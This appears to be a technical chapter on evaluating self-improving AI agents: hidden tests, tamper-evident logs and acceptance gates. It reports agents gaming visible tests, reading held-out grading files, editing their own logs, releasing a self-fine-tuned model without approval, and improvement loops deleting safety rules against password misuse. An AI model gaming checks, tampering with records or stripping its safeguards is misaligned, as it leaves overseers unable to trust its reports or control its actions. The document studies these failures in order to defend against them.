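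Both guarantees need far more tasks than agent benchmarks usually contain. For 50 submissions, the Ladder's formula gives an error of 44 points with 100 tasks and 11 points with 10,000, even without the constant factor. Blum and Hardt tested their algorithm on submissions to a real Kaggle competition, where scoring one more prediction takes almost no time, whereas one agent task can take minutes or hours. Either algorithm might still reduce overfitting on a small hidden test, but an operator couldn't rely on the formal bound.

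### Query budgets, fresh tasks and a final set

Using a small test less often is usually the more practical option. An operator can screen candidates on the development metric and send only a few to the hidden tasks. With 100 hidden tasks, testing five equal candidates instead of 50 cuts the expected excess from 11 points to about 6, and testing only one removes it. A fixed query budget enforces this limit on a proposer that would otherwise keep submitting candidates.

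Replacing the hidden tasks periodically makes what the proposer has learned about them useless. The gate then has to rerun the current version on the new tasks. If a program generates the tasks, they are easy to replace, but new tasks from the same generator may be too similar to the old ones. They would expose a candidate that had memorised particular tasks, but might not expose one that had adapted to a quirk of the generator.

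Neither measure gives a trustworthy figure for the total improvement. To get one, the operator needs a final set of tasks that nobody consults until the search is over. Its score has no selection effect, though with 100 tasks the 95% margin is still about 10 points either way. If the operator looks at the result and then resumes the search, the final set becomes another acceptance test.

### How current systems hide their tests

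*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², in which an outer agent rewrites the code of an inner agent. The inner agent improves programs for machine learning, combinatorial problems and agent harnesses, and sees only public scores while it works. It then returns one solution per task, and the system averages those solutions' scores on held-out data to get a private grade.

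The inner agent never sees the private grades, but the outer agent reads those of all earlier versions before it writes the next one. The private grade is therefore a development metric for the outer agent, and the selection effect applies to it in full.

During an eight-day run, the outer agent made 99 proposals. The loop accepted seven, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. These figures alone are weak evidence of improvement, because about four proposals would have set a new record even if every version had been equally good and grades had varied only by chance. Two further runs accepted two and four proposals. Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that one lucky grade can make a worse agent the starting point for everything that follows.

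Better evidence comes from four outside benchmarks that had no influence on the run. The final agent beat the original on all four. It also matched or exceeded a research agent that engineers at Weco AI, the company behind AIDE², had spent two years developing. A version from the middle of the run beat the final one on two of the four, so the later acceptances may have added little.

Srikanth and colleagues used a separate set of 38 cases to measure how often an agent sped up a piece of GPU code in isolation without a matching gain in real training. The rate fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% for the final one. The engineers' agent scored 39%, only about three cases more than the final agent. One accepted change added a prompt reminding the inner agent that a private set would decide its score, but Srikanth and colleagues could not determine which changes caused the fall.

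The final agent also contained a patch that affected its own test. One task's held-out scoring script crashed on every test case if any single case failed, and the agent's code prevented the crash. Srikanth and colleagues present this as a repair, since the agent could have exploited the fault. Separation still failed, because a candidate had changed how a hidden test behaved. The same solution could score differently before and after the patch, so those grades were not strictly comparable.

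*RSI-Forge* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) turns published papers into research tasks with automatic scoring. Its policy on feedback is stricter. An agent may use the development set as often as it likes, but it gets no held-out scores while it works. Before any submitted code runs, the evaluator loads the test data into memory and deletes the copy on disk, so the code cannot open the file. The code could still read the data from memory if it ran inside the evaluator's own process.

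The held-out data also differs from the development data in some documented way beyond a random split. In a weather-estimation task, for example, the agent develops its method on 160 cases, and the evaluator grades the method on 324 cases simulated under different conditions. This guards against methods that work only under the development conditions.

Wang, Yi and colleagues ran four models on 120 of these tasks, with three successive sessions for each pairing of model and task. The test data was hidden, but some tasks left other grading files within reach. In 22 of the 480 series, the transcripts showed access to held-out material or to another run's graded record. Excluding those series changed no model's median score by more than 0.006, on a scale where the starting solution scores 0 and the target scores 1. The count is uncertain because a language model found the cases by reading transcripts,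 without human checking, and could not detect access that left no trace there.

*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* describes the tightest query budget. The agent, a language model that does chores in a simulated household, edits its own weights in sessions called nights. The system reserves 300 of the agent's 3,553 practice tasks and refuses any request to run them. After at most 20 rounds of experiments on the other tasks, the agent may ask for one confirmation, which compares the edited and unedited versions on 256 reserved tasks.

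| Night | Confirmation on reserved tasks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not requested | Withdrawn |
| 2 | 6.3 points fewer wasted steps (standard error 1.1) | Kept |
| 3 | Not requested | Withdrawn |
| 4 | No gain | Withdrawn |

The agent withdrew most of its edits, but only one of them because of the reserved tasks. On nights 1 and 3, its own experiments had already shown no gain. The edit from night 2 later reduced wasted steps by 6.4 points on further tasks that no night had used, almost exactly the confirmed figure. This agreement is expected, since testing a single edit once should not exaggerate its effect.

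The arrangement has two weaknesses. The agent makes the final decision, so it can ignore a bad result. The system also picks the reserved tasks by a fixed rule based on their names, so it appears to reuse the same 300 every night. Two confirmations reveal very little about these tasks, but the lifelong agents that *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* envisions could run hundreds, which would reveal much more.

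### What hidden tests reveal

Hidden tests can expose large failures behind an almost perfect visible score. *SpecBench* contains 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel, and each task has two sets of tests. The visible tests check features one at a time, while the hidden tests combine them as a user would. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test may need both in one query. The specification calls for all of this, and a reference program passes both sets. The measure of interest is the gap between the two pass rates,

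$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}.$$

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, had a pass rate 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests, whichever of three search methods guided it. This gap was larger on larger programs. The worst gap was 21 points for reference programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those above 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it.

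Zhao and colleagues call the gap reward hacking, but it also includes failures that involve no gaming. Making features work together is harder than making each one work alone, and weaker models had larger gaps, as we would expect if they found integration difficult. The memorising compiler was clearly gaming the tests, but a database that handles joins and grouping only separately may just have a bug. Either way, the visible score overstates what the program can do, and an acceptance gate that relied on it would keep bad candidates.

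Hidden tasks can also show whether an improved harness is better in general or only on the tasks that shaped it. Lin and colleagues measured the gain they reported for AHE on the same 89 terminal tasks that had guided its edits. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reran the method on a corrected version of that benchmark, split into 45 tasks to guide the edits, 10 to choose the best harness and 34 for the final test. Averaged over three models, the success rate on the final 34 was 63.2% with both the original and the evolved harness.

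Another comparison tested whether the search did better than repeated attempts with the original harness. When the same 89 tasks were used to guide and test the edits, the evolved harness solved 69.7% of them in one attempt, compared with 67.6% for the original. The evolving harness solved 79.0% of the tasks in at least one of its five rounds, while the original solved 82.0% in at least one of five attempts. Repeated attempts could therefore account for most of the apparent progress.

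This result is a serious warning about gains measured on search tasks, but it does not prove that AHE finds no general improvements. With only 10 tasks for choosing between harnesses, a single score had a standard error of about 15 points, so the choice was close to random. The final test on 34 tasks could have missed a real gain of a few points. Wang, Zhu and colleagues also ran the method for five rounds instead of the ten that Lin and colleagues used, and switched off a component that searches outside sources for ideas.

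Harness edits worked much better in long games with detailed feedback. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, letting Claude Opus 4.8 revise its whole harness during play raised its average score from 43.3 to 77.5. The budget was 2,000 actions in both cases. The agent adapted its harness to each game separately, and the reported score was the best it reached in that game. The gain is useful for winning those games, but it doesn't show that the harness would help with others.

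### What hiding the tests costs

A proposer that sees only a rejection cannot tell whether its candidate missed acceptance by one task or broke half the system. Proposers use detailed feedback. When Wang, Zhu and colleagues withheld all test results, so that the model had to judge its own attempts, harness evolution lowered GPT-5.4's success rate from 75.3% to 69.7%. The usual compromise is to give full feedback on the development tasks and almost none on the hidden ones, as the Infinity Machine does with its public and private splits.

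Agents can also discard good work if they never learn their hidden scores. In the *RSI-Forge* experiments, some agents submitted a solution that scored worse on the held-out data than one they had saved earlier. Development scores were a poor guide for some of them. In the sessions with usable records, 73% of the improvements that Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted were smaller than the standard error of the new score, compared with 44% for Claude Opus 5. The operator could avoid part of this loss by testing several saved versions at the end, though this would introduce a small selection effect.

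Hidden tasks also can't be used for development, which matters most for small benchmarks, such as the one whose 89 tasks were split into 45, 10 and 34. Running each task several times reduces the effect of randomness in an agent's behaviour, but the 34 tasks still cover the same range of work.

Finally, hidden tests become less useful over time, even when nobody leaks them. In the corrected terminal benchmark, 28 of the 89 tasks needed repair because outside software had changed, resource limits were wrong or instructions did not match the tests. A test also stops being informative once most candidates pass it. Experts who reviewed the *RSI-Forge* tasks gave their lowest score, 3.09 out of 5, for whether a task would still leave room for improvement after one good idea. Model developers may also have trained on public tasks or similar ones, a possibility that Wang, Zhu and colleagues raise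 for the terminal benchmark.

An operator therefore needs a supply of new hidden tasks and a record of how often the gate has used each one. Tasks the gate no longer uses can join the development set, where the proposer can study its failures in detail.

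## Logs and version history

An operator who limits how often the gate uses each hidden test has to count the uses and should keep that count in a log with the rest of the system's history. The gate reads the log to compare a candidate with earlier versions, and the proposer reads it to find faults. Someone who was not involved may also need the log months later to check whether an acceptance was justified.

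### What the log must let someone reconstruct

The log should contain the answers to five questions about every decision. In the example layout, only the recorder can write to `logs/`, so the other components send their information to the recorder. Several entries are hashes, which are short strings computed from a file's contents that change if the file changes.

| Question | What to log | Where the information comes from |
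|---|---|---|
| Which candidate ran? | A hash of its files, its parent version, and the model's name and version | The recorder, which reads the files itself |
| With which permissions? | The files, services and budget it could use | The service that enforces them |
| Against which tests? | Hashes of the test set and the scoring code | The scorer |
| With what result? | Raw output and a score for every task, including crashed runs | The scorer |
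| Who decided? | The gate's version and verdict, and the name of anyone who approved the release | The gate or the approval service |

A log entry can have too little detail to be useful. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call but leaves out the query and the reply. The paper therefore measures separately whether a log records an action and whether it has enough detail to reconstruct that action. A score with no record of the test set has the same defect, because nobody can rerun the test.

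The service that issues approvals has to record each approval itself, along with the hash of the approved version. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented case in which a firm's agent emails an attachment to an outside address. The firm's policy requires a person to approve the recipient and the attachment first. The agent's log shows that a user confirmed the email in the agent's own chat window, but the approval server has no record of an approval. The log entry proves only that the agent's interface logged a confirmation. Similarly, a proposer's note that the operator approved an edit would not prove that the operator did.

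### Outside records and the candidate's own notes

An outside recorder can prove what passed through the point where it sits, such as a tool call or a model's reply. The candidate's own notes are proof only of what it claimed, but they are worth keeping because they may explain why it did something. Ganesan learned of two gaming incidents from such reports.

Notes are very incomplete accounts of what happened. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' reports with the logs of 5,115 sessions and found that the average report mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions. Much of the omission is ordinary brevity, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. But someone who reads only the report can't tell whether an omission is harmless or important.

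Many logs that look like outside records are written by the system they describe. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that in every one, only the harness wrote the record. This is a particular problem for self-improving systems, because the candidate may often edit the harness. The version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that removed its tool-use markers was editing a log of this kind.

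Such records can also be wrong when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sends three, the harness rejects the reply and requests a single call, but it saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found rejected replies missing from the records of 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5, although each record looked complete. Of 365 unaltered records from several harnesses, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

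### Append-only storage and hash chains

In append-only storage, the recorder can add entries but cannot change or delete them. The storage service has to enforce this, for example by offering no command for overwriting. An administrator can usually get around the restriction, so designers also make logs tamper-evident, which means a change leaves a trace.

The usual method is a hash chain. Each entry stores a hash $h_i$ computed from its own record $r_i$ and the previous entry's hash:

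$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i).$$

According to *NovaFabric* (2026), the idea goes back to work by Haber and Stornetta on time-stamping.

In a toy hash chain small enough to check by hand, each record is a four-digit number, with the candidate's number first and its score second. The chain starts from $h_0 = 0$. Each new hash is 31 times the previous hash, plus the record, reduced to its remainder after dividing by 997.

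| Entry | Record | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Candidate 41 scored 62 | $(31 \times 0 + 4162) \bmod 997$ | 174 |
| 2 | Candidate 42 scored 58 | $(31 \times 174 + 4258) \bmod 997$ | 679 |
| 3 | Candidate 43 scored 65 | $(31 \times 679 + 4365) \bmod 997$ | 489 |

Suppose someone changes candidate 42's score from 58 to 68. Anyone who recalculates the second hash now gets 689, which doesn't match the stored 679. The forger can store 689 instead, but then the third hash should be 799 and the log still has 489. If the forger replaces that too, the chain is consistent again. It now ends in 799 instead of 489, which nobody will notice unless they have a copy of the 489.

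The copy of the latest hash has to be stored somewhere a forger cannot write. It also exposes a deletion at the end of the log. Removing the last entry leaves a shorter chain that is still valid, so *BioFirewall* (2026) recommends keeping both the latest hash and the number of entries outside the forger's reach.

The toy formula is easy to defeat, since adding 997 to a record leaves its hash unchanged. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log that uses SHA-256. A program checks the log and reports the first break and its type: a missing sequence number, a wrong previous hash or an altered entry.

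A secret key can make forgery harder still, because someone without the key cannot recalculate the hashes. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a keyed chain against five kinds of tampering, including altered fields, reordered entries and forged hashes, and detected all 500 attempts. This result is expected as long as the key stays secret. The tests did not include removing the final entry, which even a keyed chain would not reveal without an outside copy.

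How often to copy the latest hash depends on how much history the operator can tolerate losing. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which is about robots controlled by language models, suggests copying it after every privileged action in high-risk settings. In a self-improving system, a good time is just before each acceptance decision, so that nobody can later change the scores behind that decision without being noticed.

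A protected domain run by the operator is enough to catch a candidate that rewrites the log, but it doesn't protect against the operator. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes this point about append-only logs in general. A developer who wants outsiders to trust its history should therefore give the hashes to someone else.

Version control has the same weakness. Git links commits by hash, but anyone who can write to a repository can usually rebuild its history. In AHE, the Evolve Agent makes the commits. The loop also saves a copy of each round's harness in the runs directory, which the agent may read but not edit, so that copy is better evidence of what the loop tested.

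### Missing entries

A hash chain protects only the entries written to it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) lists completeness as a non-goal for this reason. Dai and colleagues demonstrated the problem by adding a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding tool, and then making aider write false records. The chain verified every time, although in 14 runs aider left out a reply from the model and in 14 it added a sentence that the model never produced.

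Omitted log entries are harder to detect than altered ones because altering an entry can cause a mismatch with a stored hash, while never writing it causes none. Zhao gives a short proof that a procedure that reads only the log cannot correctly certify that every action was approved. In one possible history, an agent takes two approved actions and logs both. In another, it also takes a third, unapproved action but logs only the first two. The logs are identical, so the procedure must reach the same verdict in both cases. Signatures and hash chains don't help, because the missing action changes neither. One well-documented violation is enough to refute the claim that every action was approved, but supporting that claim requires a record that would have shown any violation.

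Missing log entries can hide a selection effect. Suppose 50 equally good candidates take a hidden test of 100 tasks, but the log leaves out 45 of them. The best score then looks like the best of five, so a reader would expect it to be exaggerated by about 6 points when the true figure is 11.

Sequence numbers help if the recorder assigns them as events arrive, because a later deletion leaves a gap. A candidate that numbered its own entries could skip an event and give its number to the next one. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes a separate count for each channel, such as model calls, tool calls and writes to memory. Actions on a channel the recorder does not monitor get no number, so their absence from the log leaves no gap.

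Independent counts cover some of those cases. In another part of Zhao's invented example, the agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails, but the mail gateway delivered four. The agent may have bypassed its log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account, and the mismatch alone does not show which. An operator of a self-improving system could similarly compare the number of test runs in the log with the number of times the scorer started, and the logged model calls with the provider's bill.

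Dai and colleagues built a fuller check of this kind. Their sandbox kept its own ledger of what passed between the harness and the model and of what the harness did to its environment. They compared this ledger with the harness's record, counting anything found only in the ledger as an omission and anything found only in the record as a fabrication. On runs with GPT-5.5, with the rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 clean records.

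Readers without the ledger did much worse. On an earlier set of 115 records, the language model that best distinguished altered copies from originals flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. A majority vote of human readers flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals. The alterations were deliberately subtle, so cruder tampering might be easier to spot, but having a model read a log is a poor substitute for keeping a second record.

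### Exo's protected history

*Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy et al., 2026) describes an agent that rewrites its own harness during a task. A faulty edit can disable both the agent and the code it would use to repair itself. An edit can also erase the record of what the agent has already tried.

Exo therefore has two layers. The editable layer, a program called the executor, contains the prompts, the tools, the memory handling, the code that selects what the model sees, and the strategy for further improvement. The protected layer holds the execution history, a store of old file versions, the credentials, the interface to the sandbox, and a guardian that controls which executor is active.

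Krentsel and colleagues write the state at step $t$ as $s_t = (d_t, e_t, \pi_t)$, where $d_t$ is stored data, $e_t$ is the sandbox and $\pi_t$ is the active executor. A protected mechanism $K$ carries out each operation $a_t$ that the executor chooses, so that $s_{t+1} = K(s_t, a_t)$. If $H(d_t)$ is the history at step $t$, every operation must satisfy

$$H(d_t) \preceq H(d_{t+1}),$$

which means that each history is a prefix of the next. A history of events A and B can become A, B, C but not A, C. The condition also allows the history to stay the same after an action, so it rules out erasure but not omission.

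Replacing the executor takes four steps:

1. The agent edits the executor's source code, which is available in its sandbox.
2. It asks the guardian to activate the new version, $\pi'$.
3. The guardian builds $\pi'$ and applies a check, $G$.
4. If $\pi'$ passes, it becomes the active executor, $\pi_{t+1}$. If it fails, the current executor stays active.

The history records the request and the outcome either way. By default, $G$ checks only that the code builds. A version that builds but works worse will pass, so in practice the agent decides which edits are improvements. Krentsel and colleagues suggest stricter guardians that run trials, use a language-model judge or ask a person, but leave them to future work.

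Exo can roll back the executor, the stored data and the sandbox separately. Restoring an old executor also goes through the guardian. The history keeps both the failed version and the rollback, so the agent can still learn from the failure. But Docker snapshots of the sandbox leave out the memory of running processes, and no snapshot can undo effects outside the system, such as an email already sent. If a new executor hangs, something other than the executor has to stop it and start a fallback.

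The proof that history survives is by induction. If the first state satisfies the condition and every operation on protected data goes through $K$, which preserves the condition, then every later state satisfies it. The proof holds only if nothing bypasses $K$. Krentsel and colleagues warn that Exo's development configuration leaves much of the system writable and does not enforce this. The core runtime is also about 20,000 lines long, which is a lot to analyse under Anderson's third requirement.

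The experiments show that Exo's agents can make good use of their history. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday requests across simulated apps, Exo and an otherwise identical agent that couldn't edit itself both passed 96.9% of the held-out tasks, but Exo's model cost was $0.141 per task and the other agent's was $0.359. Exo's history includes costs and the number of tokens reused from a cache, and the agent rearranged its prompts so that the cached share of its input rose from 57.5% to 86.1%.

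Self-editing didn't save money when tasks rarely repeated. On one-off quests in an online game, Exo cost $0.28 per quest point, compared with $0.24 and $0.21 for two other harnesses. These experiments measured cost and task success, so they don't show whether the protection would hold against an agent trying to bypass it.

### Rebuilding the state from the log

Exo keeps a history alongside the agent's other data, whereas ActiveGraph, the system described in *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026), computes its whole state from an append-only log. The log stores goals, rules, tool calls and model replies as events. Each event has an identifier, a type, its content, a timestamp and the actor that produced it, and most also link to the event that caused them. A reader can follow these links from a claim in a finished report back to the model call behind it. In a demonstration that researched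 three companies, the log had 671 events, including the records of 103 model calls.

Replaying such a log is difficult because a model may return different replies to the same request. ActiveGraph stores every reply under a hash of the full request and reuses it during replay. In strict mode, it reruns the surrounding code and reports the first event that differs from the original. It can also fork a run by copying the log up to a chosen event and continuing from there with one thing changed.

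Forking would suit self-improvement because an operator could compare what happens with and without an edit from the same starting point. Nakajima discusses this possibility but explicitly does not build or evaluate a self-improving agent. Long histories would be a problem because ActiveGraph replays the full log and cannot yet compact it. A successful replay shows that a log is consistent, but a careful forgery could be consistent too, so the system would still need a hash stored elsewhere to detect one.

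### Predictions recorded with each edit

AHE uses a change manifest to try to capture whether the proposer understood why an edit worked, which a log of edits and scores does not show. In the manifest, the Evolve Agent explains each edit before the next round tests it. An entry names the changed files, the failure behind the edit, the tasks it should fix, the tasks it might break, and the reason for editing that type of component. In the next round, the two lists of tasks are compared with the results to judge each edit.

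Lin and colleagues measured the precision and recall of these predictions over nine rounds. Precision is the share of predicted changes that happened, and recall is the share of actual changes that the agent predicted.

| Prediction | Precision | Precision of random guesses | Recall | Recall of random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the edits would fix | 33.7% | 6.5% | 51.4% | 10.6% |
| Tasks the edits would break | 11.8% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 5.4% |

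The agent predicted fixes about five times as well as chance, but it predicted breakages only about twice as well as chance. It warned 43 times that a task would break and was right five times. Another 40 tasks broke without a warning.

Some of the errors probably come from noise. Each task ran only twice per round, so luck alone could make a task seem fixed or broken. Edits from the same round also share one set of results, which makes it hard to judge any one of them. In the first round of edits, for example, the agent added 68 lines of general working rules to the system prompt and predicted that they would fix 14 tasks. A database-recovery task that was not on the list went from passing one of two attempts to passing both. The new rules seem to have helped, but the manifest did not attribute the improvement to the edit.

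A record of predicted fixes is useful for judging how well a proposer understands its failures, but the proposer's warnings about regressions cannot replace rerunning the tasks that used to pass. The predictions are evidence only if nobody can revise them after seeing the results, so the recorder should copy each manifest into the log before the test begins.

### What the proposer may read

A proposer can learn from a log without write access, since the recorder can give it a read-only copy. Read access is still a risk, because a full record of a run contains the task and often enough detail to work out the test. AHE's Evolve Agent can read complete records of the development runs and see whether each one passed. Its prompt forbids it to reverse-engineer test cases from these records or write solutions for particular tasks, but a prompt instruction is weak protection.

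Records of hidden tests are safer in a second log that only the operator and auditors can read. The system in *aiAuthZ* hashes a digest of each entry's sensitive content instead of the content itself, so an operator can erase the content later and still verify the chain. An operator could use the same method to keep both logs in one chain and give the proposer a copy without the hidden tasks. A proposer could still work out a short answer by hashing "yes" and "no" and seeing which one matches. Adding a secret random value before hashing prevents this.

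Operators can easily overlook that the candidate's own notes may leak hidden tasks. A candidate has to read a hidden task to attempt it, and in the example layout it could save a lesson from that task in `candidate/notes/`, where the proposer will find it. The operator should therefore run hidden tests on a disposable copy of the candidate and keep only its answers and the recorder's log.

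## Acceptance gates and the release decision

Acceptance is the judgement that a candidate did better than the current version, and release puts the candidate into use. In the example layout, after the recorder stores a candidate's scores, the gate reads them and writes a verdict. The releaser then uses its own credentials to copy an accepted version into `live/`.

These steps need separate owners because a test measures only part of what matters for a release. A candidate can beat the current version on 100 coding tasks and still be a poor choice for release, perhaps because it costs twice as much or because another accepted candidate has changed the same file. Mistakes at release are also more harmful, because a wrongly accepted candidate can misdirect the search but can't affect users until somebody releases it.

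The proposer should control neither acceptance nor release. If it controlled acceptance, it could keep edits that had failed their test. The household agent in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* had that power but didn't use it to keep failed edits. If the proposer controlled release, it could ignore the gate's verdict. The agent in Irregular's experiment fine-tuned a shared model and put the new version into service itself. Exo's guardian takes activation away from the agent, but its default check leaves acceptance with the agent.

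### How a gate compares two versions

A greedy gate accepts a candidate that solves more tasks in a batch than the current version. A paired gate is stricter. It uses only the tasks on which the two versions got different results, and tests whether chance could explain the difference. If the candidate fixed $a$ tasks and broke $b$, the exact McNemar test computes the probability of getting at least $a$ heads in $a+b$ tosses of a fair coin. The gate accepts the candidate if that probability is at most 5%.

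Suppose a candidate fixes eight tasks and breaks two. A greedy gate accepts it for its net gain of six. A paired gate rejects it, because ten fair coin tosses give eight or more heads 5.5% of the time. Even a candidate that breaks nothing has to fix at least five tasks to pass the paired gate, because four tosses all come up heads 6.25% of the time.

So, Liu and Long (2026), in *Masked Erosion*, give a simple approximation for both gates. Let $g$ be the candidate's true average gain per task, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the difference on a single task, and $n$ the number of tasks. The strength of the evidence is then $z = g\sqrt{n}/\sigma$, and

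$$P(\text{greedy}) \approx \Phi(z), \qquad P(\text{paired}) \approx \Phi(z - 1.645),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and 1.645 is the cut-off for a one-sided test at 5%.

| $z$ | Greedy gate accepts | Paired gate accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no real effect) | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| 1.645 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 3.29 | over 0.99 | 0.95 |

For example, an edit that fixes 20% of tasks and breaks 10% has $g = 0.10$ and $\sigma \approx 0.54$. With 40 tasks, $z$ is about 1.17, so a greedy gate accepts the edit 88% of the time and a paired gate accepts it 32% of the time. With 160 tasks, these rates rise to 99% and 76%.

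Real gates accept worthless edits less often than the first row suggests, because a greedy gate rejects ties and the exact test is conservative on small batches. When So and colleagues compared identical versions on batches of 40 tasks, the greedy gate accepted the new version 40% of the time and the paired gate 1.3%. At those rates, out of 50 candidates that change nothing, a greedy gate would accept about 20 on average and a paired gate fewer than one.

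The paired gate also rejects many real improvements. In a replay of recorded results, it accepted an edit worth 7.5 percentage points in only 8% of decisions, while the greedy gate accepted it in 96%. An operator could use the greedy gate to screen candidates on development tasks and keep the paired gate for the few that reach the hidden tasks.

### Overlapping safety rules

Both formulas depend only on task success. So et al. studied how this affects safety rules that a candidate is allowed to delete because they are in the editable text.

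Their main environment was AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated everyday apps. The agent keeps notes with login details, and in some tasks, which they call harm tasks, the notes contain another user's working password. The agent never needs that password, and a program flags any use of it. Four rules in the prompt guard against misuse:

- `AUTH` labels each note with its owner's name.
- `VERIFY` tells the agent to use a noted password only if it matches the requester's own.
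- `PROFILE` tells it to check, after logging in, that the account is the requester's.
- `CAUTION` tells it to use only the requester's passwords.

So and colleagues measured how often the agent misused a password under all 16 combinations of these rules. The results below are for two models, and each Qwen figure comes from only 30 tasks.

| Rules in the prompt | Misuse with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Misuse with Qwen3-30B |
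|---|---|---|
| All four | 0% | 0% |
| `AUTH` only | 0% | 13% |
| `VERIFY` only | 1% | 60% |
| `CAUTION` only | 17% | 47% |
| `PROFILE` only | 42% | 40% |
| None | 69% | 60% |

With DeepSeek, either `AUTH` or `VERIFY` is enough alone. Deleting one while the other remains, which So and colleagues call a masked deletion, has almost no observable effect. Masked deletions caused new harm on 1.6% of harm tasks, compared with 42% for deletions that removed the last effective protection. A batch with four harm tasks would reveal a masked deletion only about 6% of the time, since $1 - 0.984^4 \approx 0.06$.

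A masked deletion uses up spare protection. The margin, as So and colleagues define it, is the smallest number of further deletions that would push misuse above 5%. With DeepSeek, the full set of rules has a margin of 2. The figure for `PROFILE` is partly an artefact, because the audit counts the account check that the rule itself requires. If that check is excluded, `PROFILE` also works alone and the margin rises to 3, but the comparisons between gates do not change.

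### What the gates let through

So and colleagues ran 411 improvement loops under ten gate rules. In 393 of them, a program proposed deleting one randomly chosen rule at a time. In the other 18, a language model rewrote the text freely. Most loops lasted eight rounds, with 40 tasks per batch, about four of which were harm tasks.

The table gives results for six loops per gate on AppWorld with DeepSeek. A loop counts as ending unprotected if misuse exceeded 5% with DeepSeek. The last column gives results for the final version running on Qwen3-30B instead.

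| Gate | Condition for acceptance | Ended unprotected | Mean final margin | Misuse with Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | More tasks solved | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
| Veto | Greedy, and no new harm in the batch | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% |
| Audit veto | Greedy, and 120 extra harm runs show no new harm and at most 5% in total | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
| Margin-aware | Greedy, and misuse stays at or below 5% with any one rule removed | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% |
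| Paired | Passes the McNemar test | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

Deleting a rule had almost no effect on task success here, so noise determined most of the gates' decisions. The greedy gate accepted 48% of proposed deletions and the paired gate accepted 4%. A split-half gate, which requires a gain on one half of the batch and no loss on the other, did little better than the greedy gate, accepting 44% and leaving two of six loops unprotected. The greedy gate's final versions solved 36% of fresh tasks, compared with 40% for the original.

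Gates that checked only task success accepted 32 masked deletions, and none of the 114 harm tasks in the batches used for those decisions showed new harm. The veto, which checked for harm, found it in 14 of 18 deletions that exposed the agent but in only 2 of 29 masked ones. One veto loop accepted the deletions of `PROFILE`, `AUTH` and `CAUTION` one after another. The version it kept misused passwords in 2.5% of runs with DeepSeek and 57.5% with Qwen3-30B.

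A thorough audit works if the rules don't overlap. In a variant where each danger had exactly one rule against it, the audit veto rejected all 23 deletions that a greedy gate accepted, and every loop kept all its rules. With overlapping rules, the same audit prevented immediate harm but left five of six loops with a margin of 1.

The paired gate only slows the loss of protection. Projecting the gate's AppWorld results forward, So and colleagues estimated a 0.3% chance of an unprotected version after eight rounds, 19% after 64 and 77% after 200.

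### Why a larger batch can remove more rules

A paired gate protects a rule only while deleting the rule brings no real gain, but safety checks often reduce performance. In the second environment, a simulated operations service, the agent clears stale entries from a cache, and a rule called `CONFIRM` requires it to ask the owner before deleting anything. When So and colleagues allowed only three steps per task, DeepSeek solved 30% of ordinary tasks with all four safety rules in place and 100% with none. Deleting `CONFIRM` was then an improvement by the only measure the gate had.

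In all logged decisions about planted deletions, the paired gate accepted the deletion in 9 of 292 cases with $z$ below 1.645 and in 46 of 92 cases with $z$ at or above 1.645. For three of the models, `CONFIRM` was the only rule that worked alone. The gate's loops with those models lost protection in 4, 3 and 6 runs out of 6.

In these conditions, collecting more evidence makes a loop more likely to lose its protection. To control precisely how many tasks `CONFIRM` fails, So and colleagues allowed four steps and made the owner silent on a fixed share of tasks, so that the rule failed those tasks and no others. Deleting the rule then fixes some tasks and breaks none, and the paired test needs at least five fixes to accept the deletion. If the rule fails 15% of ordinary tasks, a batch of 20 contains about three such tasks on average, and a batch of 40 contains five or six. Consistent with this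 arithmetic, all six loops kept their protection with 20 tasks per batch, and all six lost it with 40.

When following the rule meant giving up only 3% of tasks, five of six loops lost protection with 120 tasks per batch, while none did with 40. The 120-task result is less certain because those batches drew repeatedly on a pool of 60 ordinary and 60 harm tasks. Counting each task once would have reversed four of the ten acceptances at that batch size.

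A larger batch is still the right choice for measuring task success, but a more accurate gate also detects more reliably that a safety rule slows the agent down. This requires no tampering and no harmful intent from the proposer.

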